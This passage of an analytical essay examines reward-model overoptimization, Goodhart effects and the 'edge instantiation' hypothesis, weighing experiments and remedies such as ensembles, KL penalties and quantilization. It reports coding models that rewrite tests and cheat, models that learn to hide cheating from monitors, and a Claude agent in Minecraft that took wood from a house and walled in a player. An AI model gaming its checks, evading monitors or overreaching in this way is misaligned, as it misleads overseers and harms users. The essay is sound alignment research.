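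Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five separately pretrained language models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but scored the responses of optimized policies differently, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the largest reward models beat the base policy 90% of the time using an ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% using an ensemble whose members shared one, and 85.3% using a single reward model.

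But every member of the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the assistant training data were lists, but roughly half of the optimized policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that far from the training data, all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, in which case a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

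Ensembles thus help with errors specific to one reward model, such as the strange strings that don't transfer between models, but not with a preference that all the members learned from the same data or with something that none of them learned to reward. These two kinds of failure look alike on an overoptimization curve. Edge instantiation is mainly about things that none of the members learned to reward. For example, five smile recognizers trained on the same photographs might reject one another's odd mistakes, but the smallest face that all five accept could still be tiny.

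Researchers are still looking for better estimates of uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that both RLHF and DPO treat an estimated reward as if it were exact, so they will choose a very uncertain option over a well-understood one even if its estimated reward is only slightly higher. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes reward models that output a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. These methods can reduce a score only where the model's own estimate of its uncertainty is high.

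### The escapes proposed for edge instantiation

Arbital lists three possible ways out of edge instantiation, and describes each as difficult.

An agent whose objective had full coverage wouldn't reduce human freedom to zero if told to maximize human safety, because freedom would count too. Full coverage would remove the cause of edge instantiation, extremal Goodhart and overoptimization alike, since it would leave no important gap between the proxy and the true goal.

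A limited optimizer would search only for solutions that people consider ordinary, and quantilization is an attempt to build one. Yudkowsky requires more than a bound on the final choice. No stage of the agent's reasoning may push toward an extreme, and any agents it builds must be limited too. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. But if that distribution comes from engineers who run optimization software every day, starting a powerful optimizer may be normal.

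A low-impact agent would prefer plans that change little. In Arbital's example of a simple version, an agent may fill the cauldron but may not move more than 50 kilograms of material. It builds a few helpers that weigh less than that, and they build more helpers and flood the workshop. When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, nobody had a formula that captured what people mean by a small impact. He also notes that some bad solutions have little impact, so even a good formula wouldn't exclude every bad solution.

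He expects simple patches to fail because, as with the 50-kilogram rule, the search moves to the nearest unblocked strategy.

| Remedy | Extremal Goodhart | Overoptimization | Edge instantiation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Limits the search* | | | | |
| Quantilization | Limits harm to 1/q times the base policy's | Weak protection if the base policy often fails | Same limit, but useful plans may be too rare | Proof, and three simulated tasks in Carey |
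| KL penalty or early stopping | Keeps the search near familiar cases | Avoids the decline without raising the peak | Leaves the maximum unchanged | Gao and colleagues |
| χ² penalty | Limits errors on rare cases | Helps most with weak reward models | Leaves the maximum of the proxy unchanged | Proofs and tests in Huang and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues |
| Low impact | Would keep the world near familiar states | Little relevance to text responses | Proposed escape | No accepted formula in 2016 |
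| *Improves the objective* | | | | |
| Repeated labelling | Extends the familiar range | Shrinks it but doesn't eliminate it | Requires bad outcomes that people can notice and undo | *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* |
| Ensembles | Help if the models disagree in unfamiliar cases | Reduce it, sometimes to nothing measurable | Can't supply a value that every member omits | Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues |
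| Full coverage | Would remove it | Would remove it | Proposed escape | Argument only |

Limiting the search helps with all three problems, as expected, since they all grow with optimization pressure. Methods that improve the objective have more varied effects. Relabelling and ensembles clearly reduce overoptimization, and they should reduce extremal Goodhart when unfamiliar data causes it. Neither helps when the people and the models both left out a value. This difference counts against treating the three as one phenomenon, although the edge instantiation column is based on argument, since nobody has run the corresponding experiment on an agent of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

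### Do smooth gains count against patch resistance?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, overoptimization fell steadily with larger reward models and more comparisons, and Coste and colleagues found that ensembles added to the gains from both. If each fix only led the policy to an equally bad exploit, the gold reward shouldn't have improved so regularly.

But these improvements aren't patches in Yudkowsky's sense, because a patch forbids one bad solution, while 100,000 comparisons can train a reward model on many features at once. That moves the objective toward full coverage, which he accepts as a way to avoid the problem. The closest thing to a patch in the experiments is a correction for a single feature, length, which Rafailov and colleagues added to direct alignment training. It changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but overoptimization didn't go away and may have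 become worse. Patch resistance predicts this, though one correction on one summarization task is weak evidence.

The smooth gains conflict with a stronger claim on Arbital, that moderate extra effort on safety hardly improves the final outcome. In the measured range, such effort improves it predictably. But Yudkowsky was writing about advanced agents, and he warned that early versions of the problem might look easy to patch, leading developers who relied on experiments to think wrongly that they had solved it. The gains fit that warning and the view that the problem is tractable equally well.

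They also describe the part of the search around the peak. A better reward model moves the peak further out, but the response that the model scores highest may be as bad as before. The reward model that scored optimized gibberish above GPT-5's answers was larger than the gold model in the 2022 experiments.

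## Do the scaling results confirm edge instantiation, or show a milder effect?

The scaling experiments give good evidence that weak optimization can hide a flaw in an objective, which is one part of the edge instantiation hypothesis. They give much less evidence about what happens at the maximum, which is the part that makes the hypothesis alarming.

### The five claims, one at a time

The scaling curves don't test the claim that the maximum is an unintended extreme, because the searches behind them weren't designed to find the maximum. The best evidence comes from direct searches for high-scoring text, which found mostly sensible single words but gibberish at longer lengths. One training run, in *Better Call Reward* (2026), did reach a boundary. A legal reasoning model rewarded for surface features of its answers kept increasing them until it reached its token budget, the limit on how much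 it could write.

The evidence that the pull toward extremes is systematic is mixed. Optimized answers grew longer in several unrelated experiments, but the strangest exploits differed from one reward model to the next. The clearest example of a predictable direction comes from outside language models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In one traffic task, the true goal was mainly a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp so that it never slowed the traffic. The proxy did not measure how long anyone waited, and a designer who noticed that omission could have predicted the direction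 of the exploit.

The claim that weak search hides the problem has the best support. True quality rises before it falls with best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct preference training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives an example from programming problems. For about ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then solved the problems properly until about step 25, when they began to cheat successfully. The pattern held for two models and five random seeds. Someone who stopped at step 20 might have concluded that training had cured the cheating. But this claim doesn't distinguish edge instantiation from rival explanations, because many kinds of proxy error would also do little harm under light optimization.

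Scaling studies contain little evidence on whether the problem returns after patches, apart from the length correction that failed to remove overoptimization. Work on coding agents is more relevant. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites earlier findings that models may learn to hide cheating from a monitor when developers add the monitor to the reward. This is very close to a nearest unblocked strategy. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after finding it. They think the difficulty is that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, but no experiment has measured this.

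The 2022 results are in tension with the claim that the problem is far worse in more capable agents, because a policy five times larger peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may only be better at modeling the human demonstrations it learned from, and no better at searching for high scores. In a forum summary, they call this evidence "very preliminary". In several of Pan and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, agents with more parameters often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. But in a version of the Atari game that rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks also did better on the true goal.

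The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about agents that gain new options or search more of them. Small and large language models can both write any text, so they differ in skill but not in the options open to them.

### How close did the searches come to the maximum?

Best-of-60,000 spends about 10 nats of KL divergence. Suppose that the reward model's highest-scoring response is 300 tokens long, and that the base policy gives each token a probability of e^(−1), or about 37%, after the ones before it. The probability of the whole response is then

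e^(−300) ≈ 10^(−130)

A policy that always gave this response would be 300 nats from the base policy, thirty times as far as best-of-60,000 sampling. Finding the response by sampling from the base policy would take around 10^130 draws.

This calculation overstates the gap in one respect. A policy that always gave one particular *sensible* 300-token answer would also be 300 nats from the base policy. The more useful quantity is the total probability of responses that score about as high as the maximum. If there are e^250 of them, each with probability e^(−300), a policy that chooses among them at random is only 50 nats from the base policy.

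One nat per token is probably far too low for strange text, though. Kwa and colleagues found a 1,340-nat adversarial string about 133 tokens long, which is about 10 nats per token. At that rate, 300 tokens would come to about 3,000 nats.

Developers also have a reason to stop early. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit on true reward in their model stops rising at 13 nats or sooner. Developers who follow this advice avoid most of the danger but learn very little about the maximum.

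Reinforcement learning is the best answer to the reach argument because it moves policies much further from the base policy than best-of-n does. One of the summarization policies from 2020 was 250 nats from its base policy. If its summaries were about 50 tokens long, their average negative log-probability under the base policy was at least five nats per token, which makes them very unusual text. Human approval fell as the policies moved away, but the published curve shows no sudden collapse. In the experiment on repeated rounds of training, policies also went beyond 200 nats, and gold reward fell below the base policy's without any obvious sudden drop.

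So the measurements extend beyond 10 nats. But a policy that has moved 250 nats may still be far from the reward model's maximum, since KL divergence doesn't measure direction. It may have drifted, or settled on a mediocre exploit that small training steps couldn't improve. Comparing its proxy score with the best score from a direct search on the same reward model would show how much higher the score could have gone.

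### What counts as catastrophic

In most overoptimization experiments, the policy loses part of what it had gained. In the clearest decline that Raychev and colleagues measured, a policy lost about 300 Elo points, enough for the gold model to prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. This is a serious loss for a developer, but the developer could go back to the earlier version.

Kwa and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic when the true value falls back to the base policy's level. Users then gain nothing from the optimization, but they are no worse off than without it. Some measured results fall below that level. In one case, best-of-n did worse than random selection on programming problems.

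Marklund and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe relative to an uninformed policy, which for a language model would be something like an untrained network writing random tokens. A trained base policy is far better than that, so a chatbot can perform much worse than its base policy without being catastrophic in their sense. In their electricity-grid example, the baseline is the grid as people run it today, and the catastrophe is a blackout.

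The disasters on Arbital, such as a world turned into tiny smiling faces, are worse again, because nobody is left to correct the mistake.

| Outcome | Who calls it catastrophic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the gain is lost | None of these writers | Common in overoptimization experiments |
| True value returns to the base policy's | Kwa and colleagues | Theorem for heavy-tailed error; some measured runs fall this far or further |
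| True value falls below an uninformed policy's | Marklund and colleagues | Theorem for very capable agents |
| Ruin | Yudkowsky | Thought experiments; a related theorem on unlimited loss |

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the scale of benign, weak and strong Goodhart, which describes the direction of the curve but not its depth. A policy in the strong regime can therefore still be much better than when it started.

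Text experiments couldn't have shown a catastrophe, because the responses affect only a judge's score. We should therefore expect mild results from this setup even if an agent controlling a power grid would cause a catastrophe by optimizing the same objective.

An outcome can also be extreme without being severe. In *Better Call Reward*, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 over the second half of training and the true reward averaged 0.03. The model had pushed its answers to the token limit, which gained almost nothing but didn't do much damage either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar result in prompt optimization. A revised prompt copied the wording of the expected explanations. This raised a measure of how well the model's explanations matched them from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no more precise at identifying defects.

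### Smooth curves and sudden failures

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, expect extremal Goodhart to change behavior sharply, "often with little or no warning". The curves that Gao and colleagues measured are smooth, which at face value counts against the idea that they show extremal Goodhart, at least in its sharp form.

But best-of-n would produce a smooth curve even if the proxy failed abruptly. Suppose the true reward is 0 for responses that the proxy ranks in the top 0.1% and 1 for all others. The response with the highest proxy score among n draws is outside that top group with probability 0.999^n, which gives these average true rewards.

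| Draws (n) | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 nats | 0.01 |

A vertical cliff in the proxy has become a slope about four nats wide.

Averaging over prompts smooths the curve further. In the riddle from the 2022 experiment, the gold score dropped sharply when the proxy's top-scoring answer was no longer the sponge. If thousands of prompts have drops like this at different points, their average declines gradually. An agent that carries out a single plan would face one of these sharp drops rather than the gradual average decline.

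Pan and colleagues did find abrupt changes. As they increased the size of their networks, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases behavior also changed suddenly. They call these sudden changes phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from visible trends won't catch them all.

The traffic task helps explain why. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all eleven travel at 27 meters per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten travel at 30 and the average is

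(10 × 30 + 0) / 11 ≈ 27.3

so parking wins by about 1%. (These speeds are invented.) An agent that can't quite work out the benefit of parking will merge, and a slightly better one will park. A tiny difference in the proxy then decides between two completely different outcomes for the people in the car. Each network size was a separate training run, so a steep slope between two sizes could look like a jump, but a car that never merges is still a different kind of behavior from one that merges badly.

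Newer results on language models are mixed. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a method that rewards a policy for keeping its responses varied, instead of penalizing its distance from the base policy. Models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediate collapse, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar KL divergences. Ordinary training with a KL penalty stayed stable even at a higher learning rate, so how gentle a decline is depends partly on the training method.

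Sudden failures may also be predictable. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of cheating as the first training step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. The initial rate of cheating did not reliably predict the onset, because a model that rarely cheated at the start could reach that point sooner than one that cheated more. They built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, how likely the model is to solve it, cheat or do something else. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast the onset in eight new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its forecasts of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each setup.

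This helps developers who know what kind of cheating to expect. The simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that recognizes the exploit, so developers can't use it to anticipate an exploit that nobody has seen. Similarly, Gao and colleagues think the trends they measured could break if models one day become able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, which they consider plausible.

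### Confirmation, a milder effect, or weak evidence?

Some researchers see a close link between measured proxy failures and the theoretical worries. Gao and colleagues compare their reward models' failures on unfamiliar responses to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a proxy that omits something people value can cause an unlimited loss. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts simple grid-world tests for language models, concludes that reward hacking is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". On this reading, the curves show small-scale edge instantiation, because the objective stays the same while the search gets stronger, and the proxy keeps rising as the true value falls. But heavy-tailed noise or a moderate dependence between error and quality can produce the same shape without any unintended extreme at the maximum.

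Others could fairly conclude that overoptimization is a separate, milder problem, because it shrinks as reward models improve and developers can often avoid it by stopping optimization earlier. Aouad and colleagues' model of the best achievable gain also has no special region at the extreme. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that failure in large models "rarely looks like total task collapse" and that the models instead learn to look good under evaluation. The survey doesn't argue that edge instantiation is a different phenomenon, but its description fits that conclusion. However, all this evidence comes from the amount of optimization pressure developers apply now, so it doesn't test what happens at the maximum.

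The scaling curves seem to provide little evidence for deciding between edge instantiation and a milder effect. Yudkowsky expected edge instantiation to be much less severe in agents that aren't advanced, and Demski and Garrabrant warned that weak optimization might reveal no problem at all. A mild early decline is therefore compatible with their views, but someone who expected only a mild problem would also have predicted it.

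A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such a result should change anyone's mind. Say the probability of seeing a mild early decline is 0.95 if edge instantiation is true and 0.8 if the real effect is only a milder one. Seeing the decline multiplies the odds in favor of edge instantiation by

0.95 / 0.8 ≈ 1.19

A person who started at 50% should move to about 54%. Repeating the experiment with a new reward model would add even less, because results from such similar experiments aren't independent.

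A reasonable objection to this defense is that it lets supporters of edge instantiation explain away any reassuring experiment by calling the system weak. The objection isn't decisive, because the hypothesis does make predictions about stronger search. But its supporters should say in advance how strong a search would have to be before good results counted against it.

Some people argue that today's language models don't really have edge instantiation problems because their training regularizes them. They learn to write what people would write, which keeps their plans close to normal, much as a quantilizer would. This probably explains part of their good behavior, although Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF. But the argument concerns the pressure on present models. A system that could find effective plans well outside ordinary human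 behavior might not stay so close to normal, depending on how the regularization works.

Some anecdotes from the game *Minecraft* point the other way. A Claude agent asked to collect wood took it from someone's house. When told to protect a player, Claude built walls around the player whenever monsters came near, which also stopped the player from moving. The second case resembles Arbital's warning that maximizing human safety would drive human freedom to zero, although walls in the game are easy to knock down.

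### Results that would discriminate

A result is informative when the two sides expect different things. Suppose researchers gave a series of increasingly capable agents the same learned objective in a rich simulated world where mistakes had lasting effects. Under edge instantiation, the loss of true value should keep growing, and separate runs should end at similar extremes, in directions explained by what the designers left out. If the effect is milder, the loss should level off, and the highest-scoring plans should be wasteful or odd but still usable. To continue with invented numbers, if a steep and repeatable loss had a probability of 0.7 under edge instantiation and 0.05 under the milder effect, seeing one would multiply the odds of edge instantiation by 14, raising a person's confidence in it from 50% to 93%.

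For reward models, the most useful test would be to search much harder than ordinary training does and measure the true quality of the highest-scoring *readable* responses. If they were excellent, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the maximum is an unintended extreme, at least for readable text. If they were consistently bad in the same few ways, that would support the claim much more strongly than another curve that rises and gently falls.
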